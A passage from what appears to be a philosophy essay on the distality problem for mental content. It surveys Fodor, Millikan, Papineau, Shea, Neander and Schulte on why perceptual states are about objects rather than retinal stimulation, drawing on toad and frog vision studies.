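But the result depends on what counts as a crossing. Davidson's speaker and interpreter have separate brains, so their chains can't cross inside one. Fodor's two chains end in the same woman's brain, and if her visual routes join at a neural state N, both chains include an occurrence of N. If a crossing is any *type* of event that the chains share, then, traced back from the brain, they cross at N before they reach the dog. Fodor has to say that a crossing is a particular thing, and that N's actual occurrence is a different event from the one that would have occurred at the other window, while the dog is the same animal in both cases. This seems a fair reply, but it picks out a particular dog, and R is a type of state that is supposed to mean "dog" on every occasion.

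A second case is harder for Fodor. The woman stays at the left-hand window, but a papier-mâché dog replaces the real one and produces the same retinal pattern. She would still have gone into R. The two causal chains now start from different objects and meet at the retina. So the chains share the dog if we vary the viewer's position, but they share only the retinal pattern and what follows it if we vary the object. Fodor can't prefer the first variation on the ground that R is about the dog, because that is what he is trying to explain. Davidson didn't face this choice, because two people can't look from the same place at the same time. Since Fodor replaces the second person with a counterfactual version of the first, he needs a separate reason to vary the viewer's position rather than the object.

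Triangulation also doesn't explain error. When the woman mistakes a fox for a dog, the chains to the two windows cross at the fox, so Fodor would still need asymmetric dependence, or something like it, to explain why R is false that evening. If she is watching a dog on television, the chains cross at the screen before they reach the dog, although most people would say her thought is about the dog.

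Fodor's later book with Zenon Pylyshyn, *Minds without Meanings*, again starts from perception. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that in the core cases people refer to things by responding causally to what is inside their "perceptual circle". They recognise that reference also extends beyond the circle, since people could refer to paramecia before there were microscopes. A circle that contains only what a person perceives would leave out her retina, but we would then need to explain why she perceives the dog and not the retinal pattern, which is close to the original question.

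### Whether the dependences presuppose meaning

Many critics have argued that the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. R is presumably some set of chemical events in the brain, and many natural causes should be able to produce such events independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why foxes should be able to produce R only because dogs can. If the reason is that R means "dog" and the person associates foxes with dogs, the dependence comes from R's meaning and can't be what gives R that meaning.

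Putnam objects using the word "soldier". Both soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say it. Fodor's theory requires that soldiers would still cause the word if pretenders didn't. But as long as the word means "soldier", people who claim to be soldiers will prompt others to use it. So the most natural way to imagine that they don't is to imagine that the word means something else, and then soldiers wouldn't cause it either. Putnam doesn't see how we are supposed to decide what would happen if we can't consider what the word means.

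Cummins argues that the theory has the order of explanation backwards. He imagines a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she learned to catch them by practising on shrews, and she can't tell the two apart. Cummins thinks the mental state that either animal causes in her is about mice, and is mistaken when the cause is a shrew. Yet her response to mice is no more basic than her response to shrews, since nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe didn't need mice, and she responds to mice only because of that training. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count. But she has the same disposition towards both animals, so this doesn't make her response to mice more basic. A critic of Cummins could instead deny that her state means "mouse" and say that she relies on the tribe's medicine woman to know the difference.

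Fodor's general answer distinguishes a dependence from the mechanism that produces it. Protons affect what physicists think only through instruments, theories and inferences, all of which involve meaning. Fodor doesn't regard this as a problem because, in a passage that Cummins quotes, he writes that it is "the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation that counts" and not how the correlation comes about. His three conditions therefore still avoid semantic terms, as he requires. He treats the case of water similarly. People intend to use "water" only for stuff of the same kind as the local samples, and Fodor thinks this intention makes any application of the word to XYZ depend on its application to water. Although the intention has content, the conditions refer only to the dependence it produces.

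He also denied that we have to work out what would happen in strange situations before accepting that a law exists. For Fodor, laws connecting properties are a basic part of the world, and facts about what would happen to particular things follow from them. We can know that there is a law without knowing much about those facts. This partly answers Putnam, because our uncertainty about the imaginary cases doesn't show that there is no dependence. But it gives us no way to find out which laws depend on which.

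But avoiding semantic terms isn't enough, as Cummins's example of the cat-state showed. If the fox law depends on the dog law only because R means "dog", then Fodor has found a reliable sign of meaning, not its source. He needs an explanation of the dependence that doesn't mention meaning. The obvious one is that foxes produce retinal patterns like those that dogs produce, and those patterns cause R. But then foxes and dogs both get their power to cause R from the patterns, so the explanation that would avoid circularity gives the retinal patterns priority over dogs.

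## Theories that look to what the state is used for

Theories based on information, learning histories and asymmetric dependence all start from the causes of R, and the retinal pattern is always a nearer cause than the dog. Another group of theories starts from R's effects. On these theories, a state represents the condition that must hold for the behaviour it guides to succeed in the way that made such behaviour persist in the past. They belong to teleosemantics, which explains content by biological functions, and their best-known defenders are Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea.

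### What feeds a frog

The usual example is a simplified frog. A passing fly puts a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern sets off a state in its visual system, and the state makes the frog flick its tongue at the fly's location. Frogs do this now because it fed their ancestors, and it fed them only when prey was there. Light and retinal images don't feed a frog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

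But the frog needs light too, because in the dark it wouldn't snap at all. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, gives the standard reply. When we ask what explains the frog's success, we take it as given that the state occurs and ask what else has to be true. To see the effect of this rule, suppose that an electrode sometimes causes the state without the usual retinal pattern:

| The state occurs, the frog snaps, and ... | Does it eat if prey is there? | Does it eat if no prey is there? |
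|---|---|---|
| the usual retinal pattern is present | yes | no |
| the usual retinal pattern is absent | yes | no |

The two rows are the same, so once the state has occurred, the prey screens off the retinal pattern from the meal. The argument resembles the one about Dretske's postman, but it also applies to innate states. It also rules out causes that are too distant, since the pond where the fly hatched helps feed the frog only through the fly.

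The state is taken as given because the mechanism that moves the tongue responds to it however it arose. This mechanism needs the world to contain whatever makes the response worthwhile. A critic can reply that the rule already assumes that content depends on the needs of whatever uses the state. Artiga also cites a proof by the philosopher Manolo Martínez that an animal would be equally fit whichever link in the chain its state represented. So natural selection can't have favoured representing prey over representing light. But these theories need only the claim that prey explains the meals and the proposal that this explanation determines content.

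### Millikan's producers and consumers

Millikan (1984) treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that moves the tongue is the consumer. The content is what the messages had to correspond to on the past occasions when consumers of this kind did what led to their survival. Millikan calls an explanation of this past success "Normal", capitalized because it concerns how the consumer succeeded when it did, even if that was rare. The tongue mechanism helped frogs survive by catching food, so the frog's state means that there is frog food at a certain place.

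The messages usually form a set, and one rule links them all to the world. When a honeybee dances in the hive, the length and direction of part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar. The bees that follow the dance find food only if there is nectar at the matching place.

Dretske couldn't say whether the marine bacterium in his example represents oxygen-poor water or the local magnetic field, because the bacterium has only one way of detecting either. Millikan's theory can assign a content even in this case. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on one of Millikan's papers, explains that the bacterium's magnets help it by moving it away from oxygen, so their content is something like "this way is away from oxygen". The oxygen doesn't cause the magnets to turn, so on this theory what a state represents need not be one of its causes.

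The theory also allows a state to represent a nearby condition. If a state protects the retina from glare by making the pupil shrink, its condition for success is strong light at the eye, so that is what it represents. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to the lists of numbers that some computer programs use to stand for words, and concludes that these lists describe facts about text, namely the contexts in which the words appear.

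A snap also needs oxygen and gravity to succeed, but the frog's state surely doesn't represent them. Defenders of Millikan reply that content includes only conditions specific to the state, and oxygen is present whether or not the state occurs. This restriction wouldn't exclude the retinal pattern, which normally comes and goes with the state, so the theory also needs the rule about taking the state as given.

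Other conditions are specific but seem wrong as the content of the state. An infected fly would harm the frog, so the frog's state might mean "uninfected food". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan answers that the state could mean this only if something reaching the frog's eye carried information about infection, and nothing does. This answer makes content depend partly on the system that produces the state. The encyclopedia leaves open whether the answer fits Millikan's original theory.

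### Papineau's desires

Papineau (2016) states the general idea in *Teleosemantics*. If a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a state with behaviour B, then the state represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E.

Papineau illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which respond to one call by looking up, to another by looking down and to a third by running into trees. The first call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most such calls, because looking up at a cloud achieves nothing. If a theory instead took the call to mean its most probable cause, the call would mean "cloud".

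In creatures with desires, the end is whatever the desire is for. A belief's content is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. Suppose a woman wants to stroke a dog, goes into state R and walks out to the yard. Only a real dog will satisfy her desire, even though a papier-mâché dog would produce the same retinal pattern, so R is about the dog and not the pattern.

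This moves much of the problem from beliefs to desires. For Papineau, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it, but desires have chains of effects just as perceptions have chains of causes. A desire for water moves the hand, brings water into the body, keeps the cells working and helps the person survive. From these effects, Papineau selects the desire's "specific function", the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we treat it as a single component of a larger system. A desire for water performs this function once the person has drunk, even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless.

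This excludes effects that are too remote, but it doesn't exclude the hand's movement, which is more immediate than the drinking. Papineau could reply that wanting water doesn't always produce the same movement, since people use taps, cups and streams. That reply applies Dretske's argument from several routes to effects instead of causes, and it faces the same objection, that the desire could be for the disjunction of all the movements.

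It is also hard to divide content among beliefs. The woman acts on R together with other beliefs, such as one about where the door is. Papineau therefore first gives a truth condition to the whole set, then works out what each belief contributes by comparing sets that share it. Suppose R means only that a certain retinal pattern is present, and she also believes such patterns come from dogs. If both beliefs are true, there is a dog, and her action succeeds just as well.

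Papineau can answer that most people have no beliefs about retinal patterns. But the truth of a person's beliefs never quite guarantees success, which also depends on gravity and other conditions she has no beliefs about. A critic can count the connection between retinal patterns and dogs as another such condition. To exclude the retinal pattern as the content, Papineau needs a reason not to explain success by a belief about the pattern together with that connection.

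### Shea's unmediated explanations

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a rule against such explanations. The theory is about simple states inside people, animals and machines, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experience. It would therefore apply to the visual processing that leads to R, but not directly to R if R is a belief. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that cognitive scientists often posit representations to explain how a system manages to perform a task. Shea's definitions specify what counts as a task and which facts about a state help to explain its performance:

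- A **task function** is an outcome that a system produces robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. The outcome must also have a certain history. Either it contributed to evolutionary success, to learning or to the survival of the individual, or somebody designed the system to produce it.
- An **exploitable relation** is one that the system can use in performing its task. It may be a correlation between a state and a condition, or a correspondence of structure, like that between a map and a town.
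- A correlation with condition C is **unmediated** if it helps to explain the system's performance without our having to add that C correlates with some further condition.

A state represents C if its correlation with C is unmediated in this sense and forms part of the procedure by which the system performs its task. (Structural correspondences have a similar rule.)

Shea's main illustration is a machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. One of its internal states, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, became fixed when the machine first happened to recharge. The machine subtracts r from t and moves at a speed that depends on the difference, stopping when the difference is zero. For example, if the power source is at 10 and the machine is at 3, the difference is 7, and the machine moves until r reaches 10. If a fault makes r too high by 2, the machine stops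 at 8 and fails to recharge. We can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresents the machine's position.

But r also correlates with activity in the sensor that feeds it and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, with brightness. Either correlation could help explain how the machine reaches the power source only if we also assume that sensor activity or brightness varies with position. The correlation with position needs no such assumption, so r represents the machine's position rather than the sensor activity. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a fly at a certain place, since the retinal pattern helps explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies.

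Shea adds a test that provides evidence of content without defining it. We imagine strengthening each correlation in turn, and see which change would most improve the system's performance. The three-link chain from the discussion of statistical theories can show how this works, with prey in place of the dog:

| Change to the frog | Probability that there is prey when it snaps |
|---|---|
| none | 0.76 |
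| its state occurs exactly when the retinal pattern does | 0.82 |
| its state occurs exactly when prey is there | 1 |

Although the state's existing correlation with the pattern is the stronger one, improving the correlation with the prey would help the frog more. (If the pattern had never occurred without prey, or prey without the pattern, the two improvements would be equal and the test would not decide between them.)

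The frog's correlation with flies is mediated in the sense that it exists only because the state correlates with the retinal pattern and the pattern with flies. Shea's definition instead counts a correlation with C as mediated if we need a further correlation to get from C to the successful outcome. But Shea also wants to explain how the frog produces the same outcome from many inputs, and a full account of that would mention the retina. The definition therefore works best for the part of the explanation about why snapping was useful.

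Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that the distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations marks any difference in the world. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's state. Egan thinks an explanation in terms of nutritious objects seems more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. A preference for simple, transparent explanations is a fact about theorists, so a theory that claims to find content in nature can't rely on it. Shea had argued in the book that facts about what explains what are objective, and that if they were not, every other science would have the same problem.

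Egan's objection is strongest when the candidates are different descriptions of the same object. But a fly and a retinal pattern are different things, and only the fly can feed the frog, whatever anyone prefers. Egan could still ask why the task is catching flies and not moving the tongue when a certain retinal pattern appears, since the pattern would directly explain the tongue movement. Shea answers that moving the tongue contributed to survival only by catching food. Even if we describe the task as digesting food or surviving, the frog still needs prey, so the retinal pattern is still ruled out.

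*Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (*Towards a deflationary biosemantics*, 2026) departs further from Millikan. It proposes an account of semantic content without representation, based on meaningful interactions between living organisms. If states inside the frog don't represent anything, we no longer have to choose which of their causes they represent, but we also can't explain the machine's failure as Shea does, by what r misrepresents.

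### Flies, food and mosquitoes

Shea accepts that some contents remain indeterminate. The machine's state t could represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching, and the frog's state could mean "fly" or "flying nutritious object". Shea loosely describes what the frog represents as "flyish" and thinks that such a simple system can't support a finer distinction. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends accepting this kind of indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, argues against Dennett that indeterminacy about what natural selection has selected for is real but local, and leaves most contents fixed within narrow limits. The remaining indeterminacy doesn't bring back the distality problem, because all the candidate contents describe the same object in the same place.

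Artiga adds a step to Millikan's theory to make contents more determinate. Dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer them towards prey. Suppose they ate only mosquitoes. Millikan's theory would give a set of properties that explain the consumer's success, such as being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous. Artiga proposes that the state represents whichever property in this set best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, so the state would mean "mosquito". Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and being one kind of prey doesn't explain being another, so Artiga accepts a slightly disjunctive content in their case.

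Martínez earlier proposed that a state represents the natural kind that keeps such properties together. Artiga objects that this proposal cannot exclude light patterns, and so uses Millikan's consumer to exclude them first. The added step needs the consumer because, without it, the step could move the content past the mosquito, which explains the light pattern, to the larva, which explains the mosquito and is too distant.

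Shea objects to explanations of this kind with the example of a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools. Nearly all the pools are in pitcher plants, and the frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plant explains why the look and smell occur together with water, yet a pool without a plant would serve the frog just as well. Shea concludes that the frog represents water. Artiga could reply that the plant is not in the set, because the eggs need only the water. But the dragonfly needs only food, so Artiga would have to explain why being a mosquito belongs in the set when being a pitcher plant does not.

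### States with many uses

A person who sees a dog might stroke it, avoid it, draw it or do nothing, so the success of any single behaviour cannot determine what her perception represents. Papineau answers that the consumer of a perceptual state may be another part of the perceptual system. For example, one mechanism detects edges, and a second uses its results to build representations of whole objects. The first represents edges because the second treats its results in ways that suit edges.

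The success argument doesn't give every visual state a distant content. An early visual state might represent a sudden change of brightness in the image, if a later stage has to work out whether the change comes from an object's edge or from a shadow. This result is plausible for early vision. The argument supports distant contents most clearly for states near the end of the process, which guide action without further checks.

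Shea does not need to identify a consumer, because he asks what each state contributes to the whole system's performance. Different states usually contribute different things, which is a reason to give them different contents. A human visual system can therefore represent size, shape and movement as steps towards representing a fly. Some thoughts, such as an idle thought about a distant star, have never guided useful action. Papineau can say that the concepts in these thoughts acquired their content in useful beliefs and were then combined in new ways.

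The frog's visual system has fewer stages, and in its case the theories face an objection from vision science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, mainstream theories hold that vision represents an object's surface features before any deeper property that matters to survival. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the frog perceives food without perceiving something small, dark and moving. Shea accepts a similar result for the simplified frog and toad, and argues that a state can represent something even if the animal can't tell it apart from its imitations. Some critics ask instead what the visual system itself evolved to respond to, because whether an object is nutritious makes no difference to the frog's eye.

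## Neander's theory of what perceptual systems were selected to respond to

The philosopher Karen Neander started from the system that produces a perceptual state instead of the systems that use it. In a 2013 paper and her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, she asked what that system evolved to respond to when it produces the state.

In Neander's sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A system has a **response function** if natural selection favoured it for responding to a certain kind of thing in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the human visual system, which may have evolved partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state, RED. If so, the system has the function of producing RED in response to red things, and on Neander's theory this is why RED represents that something red is present. If a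 colour-contrast illusion produces RED when nothing red is there, RED misrepresents.

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents that C is present if and only if the system that produces it has the function of doing so in response to Cs. The theory covers only perceptual states, so it isn't meant to account for thoughts about tomorrow, which, as Millikan points out, no tomorrow has ever caused. If R is a belief that there is a dog in the yard, it may also be outside the theory's scope. The theory would then apply to an earlier visual state that responds to the dog's shape or colour.

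Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, shows how Neander's theory differs from a consumer-based theory such as Millikan's. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, whereas on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski adds that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. This seems to favour Neander, although Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu.

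### What a toad's brain responds to

Neander's main example comes from experiments on the common toad. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo Visual System*, compared what toads try to catch with what makes their neurons fire. The stimuli were black shapes moving horizontally across a white background. The experimenters started with a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres and stretched it to 2, 4, 8 or 10 times its length, either along the direction of movement (a "worm") or across it (an "antiworm"), so a worm and an antiworm of the same size differed only in orientation.

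They first counted how many times a minute each of 20 toads turned towards each shape. Then they moved similar shapes past paralysed toads and recorded the firing rates of single neurons, including 18 cells of a type called T5(2) in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. The longer the antiworm was, the less often the toads turned towards it and the less the T5(2) cells fired.

Ewert and colleagues also recorded from three types of retinal cell and two other types of brain cell. For worms, the firing of all six types had a correlation of 0.9 with the toads' behaviour. For antiworms, the correlation was 0.9 for T5(2) cells, 0.8 for one type of retinal cell and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the rest. Each correlation compares curves drawn through only five stripe lengths, so the exact figures don't mean much. But of the cells tested, only the T5(2) cells closely matched the behaviour for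 both kinds of stripe.

Later recordings from freely moving toads showed the difference more directly. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, describes a T5(2) cell that fired rapidly when a worm-like stripe entered its part of the visual field. The toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing peaked. When the same stripe moved past crosswise, the cell fired only one or two impulses and the toad stayed still. In another test, a square circled the toad at various distances. The responses of cells in the tectum depended on the square's actual size, while those of retinal cells depended on the angle it filled in the toad's view.

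Neander concludes that T5(2) firing represents that something small and elongated is moving in the direction of its long axis. The worms that toads eat have this combination of features, but they are also worms and also food. To choose among properties like these, Neander asks which of them make a difference to the effect. Suppose an event has two properties, D and Q, and causes a certain effect. It does so in virtue of D rather than Q if:

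1. the effect would still have occurred if the event had had D but not Q; and
2. the effect would not have occurred if the event had had Q but not D.

Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, applies this test to the toad. Its T5(2) cells fire at a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement but not at food with the wrong shape or movement, so they fire because of the shape and movement. The same was true of the toad's ancestors, and natural selection can't have favoured toads for being sensitive to food as such if no toad ever was.

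This means that a toad makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at cardboard. Neander can still point to other perceptual errors, though some critics thought this left no room for any. Part of the toad's thalamus normally inhibits T5(2) cells when an object is extended across its direction of movement. When Ewert destroyed this area, the cells no longer responded differently to worms and antiworms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that frogs with such damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs. On Neander's theory, their visual states misrepresent these things as small and elongated.

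Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, argues that T5(2) firing also represents prey. Neander's content explains how the toad's visual system processes what it sees, but Collier thinks we need the content "prey" to explain why snapping is appropriate. Ewert also prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, though by "prey" he means a category defined by the shapes and movements of the things toads try to catch. Collier and Neander disagree about how the toad represents the object in front of it. Both assume that the state is about that object, and neither has yet ruled out that it is about the light the object reflects.

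### Why the light is still a candidate

A worm can make a T5(2) cell fire only through the light that reaches the toad's eye. Toads whose cells responded to worm-like objects caught more food, and the cells responded to these objects by responding to certain patterns of light. According to Balthazar, Neander accepts that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding both to worm-like objects and to those patterns of light. If a state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to, T5(2) firing represents both. The same reasoning applies to retinal activity and to every later step before the cell fires.

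Neander's test for properties doesn't exclude the light. The test applies to properties of a single event, such as a worm's shape and its food value, but the worm's movement and the arrival of light at the eye are separate events. Extending the test to separate events would favour the light, because the right pattern of light would make the cell fire even without a worm-like object, whereas such an object wouldn't make the cell fire in the dark.

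Neander therefore added a condition. A perceptual state represents C and not a nearer cause P if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to Cs; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing the state in response to Ps, this was because responding to Ps was a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

The toad's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to worm-like objects, but not the reverse, so the content is the object and not the light.

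Garson describes the same asymmetry in terms of information. The pattern of light carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. When only one of two candidates carries information about the other, Neander takes the content to be the one that the information is about.

This requires a different notion of information from the ones Dretske and the statistical theorists use. For Neander, a particular event carries information about another if the other caused it. An event's effects do not cause it, so on this definition it carries no information about them.

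Probabilities don't provide this asymmetry. In the three-link chain from the discussion of statistical theories, the dog and the retinal pattern each make the other more likely. If carrying information just meant raising a probability, each would carry information about the other, and Neander's rule couldn't single out either one.

The rule also works when there is only one route from an object to a state. Dretske thought that a bacterium with a single magnetic sensor had no determinate capacity for error. If its magnets represent anything, Neander's rule implies that they represent the direction of the earth's field, because the bacterium responds to the earth's field by responding to the field at its own position. A bar magnet would then make them misrepresent that direction. The rule excludes oxygen-poor water as what the magnets represent, since it doesn't cause them to turn.

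Neander's causal definition secures the right direction along a causal chain, but it does so by excluding any distant property that isn't part of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Todd Ganson about the perception of distance. Some visual cues correlate with an object's distance although the distance doesn't cause them. A visual system can use such a cue to estimate the distance, but on Neander's theory the resulting state can't represent the distance, because the distance is not among its causes.

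### Whether the rule has any independent support

Collier finds Neander's condition somewhat ad hoc, and asks what reason there is to accept it other than to save the theory. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether the condition is consistent with her basic idea that a state represents what its producer is supposed to respond to. The toad's visual system is supposed to respond to light, but the added condition excludes light from what the state represents.

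Neander has a reasonable answer to part of this. Biologists often rank functions as means and ends. The heart contracts in order to pump blood, not the reverse. This ranking depends on what selection favoured and why, so Neander didn't invent it to solve the distality problem. It is less clear why content should follow the end rather than the means. An obvious answer is that the toad needs to deal with the objects around it and has no use for light in itself, but this relies on what the toad does with its visual states, which is where consumer-based theories start.

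Collier offers a different way to exclude the light. He uses Dretske's idea of a channel condition, which lies between the source and the receiver and generates no new relevant information, like the wire between a petrol tank and its gauge. Collier suggests that selection determines what counts as the channel for the toad, and that no reasonable biologist would want to model the light between the worm and the T5(2) cell.

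Collier's solution seems to me weaker than Neander's rule, and he admits that it isn't perfect. Vision scientists do model the light that reaches the eye, and Ewert and colleagues specified their stimuli for the paralysed toads in degrees of visual angle. The pattern of light also differs from an intact wire, which stays the same whatever the level in the tank, because the pattern changes whenever the worm moves and can occur when there is no worm.

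### What keeps content from going too far

Neander's rule favours the farther of two candidates, so it needs some limit. Without one, the rule could pass over the worm-like object a toad responds to and select the worm's own causes, or the food the toad gets by responding to it.

The limit comes from the first condition, which requires that selection favoured the system for responding to the candidate. Food value doesn't qualify because it doesn't cause T5(2) cells to fire. The light shining on the worm comes earlier in the causal chain than the worm's surface, and according to Collier, Neander excludes it because the cells are not sensitive to that light as such. Neander could exclude the egg from which the worm hatched because, although it is among the causes of the cells' firing, responding to eggs did nothing for the toad's ancestors. A worm that had come from nowhere would have fed them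 just as well.

So the rule gives the intended result as long as nothing behind the visible surface is both a cause of the toad's state and something that toads benefited from responding to. Peter Schulte, who accepts most of Neander's theory, constructed a case in which something is both. As Garson describes it, certain insects turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The chain is as follows:

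```
potassium in the insect  →  red surface  →  light at the eye  →  toad's visual state
```

Potassium turns the insect red, so it is a cause of the toad's visual state. Selection favoured toads that responded to potassium-rich insects, which they did by responding to red ones. The red surface carries information about the potassium, but not the reverse. Neander's rule therefore implies that the toad's state represents the insect as rich in potassium. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent the surface features of objects, not hidden properties, so this result is wrong by her own standards.

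Neander might appeal to her test for properties. The toad would snap at an insect painted red whether or not it contained potassium, and would ignore a potassium-rich insect painted brown. The toad therefore responds because of the colour, not the potassium. This argument would work if the colour and the potassium were two properties of one event. But Schulte can describe them as separate events, since the insect first takes in potassium and then turns red. A more distant event always does worse on this test than a nearer one through which it acts. So if the test ruled out the potassium, it would also rule out the red surface, which does worse than the light it reflects.

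Neander could instead accept that the toad's state represents potassium. But a second population of toads could have the same visual system and hunt red insects that are nutritious for some reason unrelated to their colour. These toads' visual state would represent only red, because nothing useful to them causes the colour. The two populations would represent different things despite processing what they see in the same way. This is awkward for Neander, because one of her arguments for surface contents is that they explain visual processing.

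According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte thinks the problem may extend beyond imaginary insects to actual cases, arguably including smell. Suppose a fly has evolved to approach the molecules that rotting meat gives off. The meat causes the molecules to be in the air, and the fly responds to the meat by responding to them. Neander's rule then implies that the fly's olfactory state represents the meat and not the odour. Some people will find that acceptable, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that perception represents only what is on the surface.

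Price calls this the "far-out" version of the distality problem, but Garson denies that it is a version of that problem. In the potassium case, everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and they disagree only about which property the state attributes to it. Garson therefore considers this a vertical question, which a solution to the distality problem doesn't have to answer.

Garson is right that the colour and the potassium belong to the same insect. But they are also different links in a causal chain, unlike the worm's food value and shape. We can also change the example so that the two links belong to different objects. Suppose that potassium-rich insects stay the same colour but turn the leaves they sit on red, and that toads have evolved to approach red leaves because the insects are usually underneath. Neander's rule now implies that the toad's visual state is about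 a hidden insect, even though the toad can see only a leaf. The disagreement is now about which object the state is about, so it meets Garson's own description of the distality problem. The case of the fly and the meat is similar, because the molecules at the fly's antennae are no longer part of the meat.

Schulte's answer is a rule of immediacy. After other conditions have reduced the list of candidates, a perceptual state represents the most immediate cause that remains. In the potassium case, the two theories give these results:

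| Cause of the toad's state | Neander's rule | Schulte's rules |
|---|---|---|
| light at the eye | a means to something farther | excluded before the last step |
| the insect's red surface | a means to something farther | the content |
| potassium in the insect | the content | less immediate than the surface |

Schulte's rule also selects the red leaf over the hidden insect, the odour over the meat, and the dog over the open gate that let it into the yard. Garson finds the rule plausible but thinks it answers a different question.

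But the rule of immediacy can't solve the distality problem alone. It would select the neural event just before the toad's state if it were applied to every cause of that state. Schulte first has to exclude the light, the retina and the earlier brain activity, using perceptual constancy and a preference for natural over disjunctive causes.

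## Whether perceptual constancy rules out proximal content

Schulte, like Dretske in 1981, appeals to perceptual constancy, the fact that a perceptual state can stay the same while the stimulation changes. Both conclude that the state is about the object and not the stimulation.

The argument from perceptual constancy works only if no nearer cause is present every time the object produces the state. A retinal image of one particular height clearly isn't always present, but we can describe stimulation in many ways, and some less obvious pattern might be. Whether there is one depends on how visual systems achieve constancy.

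### How visual systems deal with ambiguous stimulation

More than one scene could have produced any given image on the retina. A square table seen at an angle can produce the same image as a table of a different shape, and a white object in dim light can reflect as much light into the eye as a grey object in bright light.

Tyler Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* builds a theory of perception on how visual systems deal with this. As Adams and Maher summarise it in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, the processing that leads from stimulation to perception follows regularities that Burge calls "formation principles", which favour causes that are likely in the animal's usual surroundings. Tables rarely change shape as people walk round them, so a series of changing images leads to the perception of one table with a fixed shape. The perceiver doesn't reason through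 this process. In unusual surroundings the same processing leads to the wrong result, which is how Burge explains misperception.

Burge also uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensory response. On his view, a sensory state represents something if and only if a constancy mechanism produces it. He doesn't think biological functions alone could make this distinction, since a fast, inaccurate sensory system may serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one. *Perceptual representations* (Schulte 2015) argues that Burge's insights fit a teleosemantic theory that starts from the producer of a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* list another teleosemantic theory with a constancy requirement, de Souza Filho's (2018).

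Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough to make a state represent anything. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and an animal can shiver when it isn't, so shivering can go wrong, as perception can. Burge counts shivering as a mere response because it concerns the animal's own body, but Adams and Maher see no reason why the distance of the cause should matter. They add that a system has content of its own only if it can change its behaviour in response to its errors, and that a constancy mechanism can't do this. Both objections are about whether a state represents at all, so someone could accept them and still use constancy to decide which cause a state represents, once something else had shown that it represents one.

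### Schulte's argument from the toad

Schulte's 2018 argument, which Balthazar quotes, is about the toad's T5(2) cells. They respond in the same way to an elongated object 1 centimetre high whether it is some way off, with a retinal image 2° high, or very close, with an image 32° high. (By simple geometry, the object is about 29 centimetres from the eye in the first case and less than 2 centimetres in the second.) The argument uses the idea of a normal cause, which is a cause of the kind that operated on the occasions that led natural selection to favour the visual system:

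1. On those occasions, worm-like objects were at different distances and produced different retinal patterns.
2. So no single type of retinal pattern was present on all of them.
3. A worm-like object was present on all of them.
4. So the system has the function of producing T5(2) firing in response to worm-like objects, but not in response to any particular retinal pattern.

Neander accepted that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to light as well as to objects, and ranked one function above the other. If Schulte is right, the ranking is unnecessary, because the system does not have the function of responding to any particular pattern of light.

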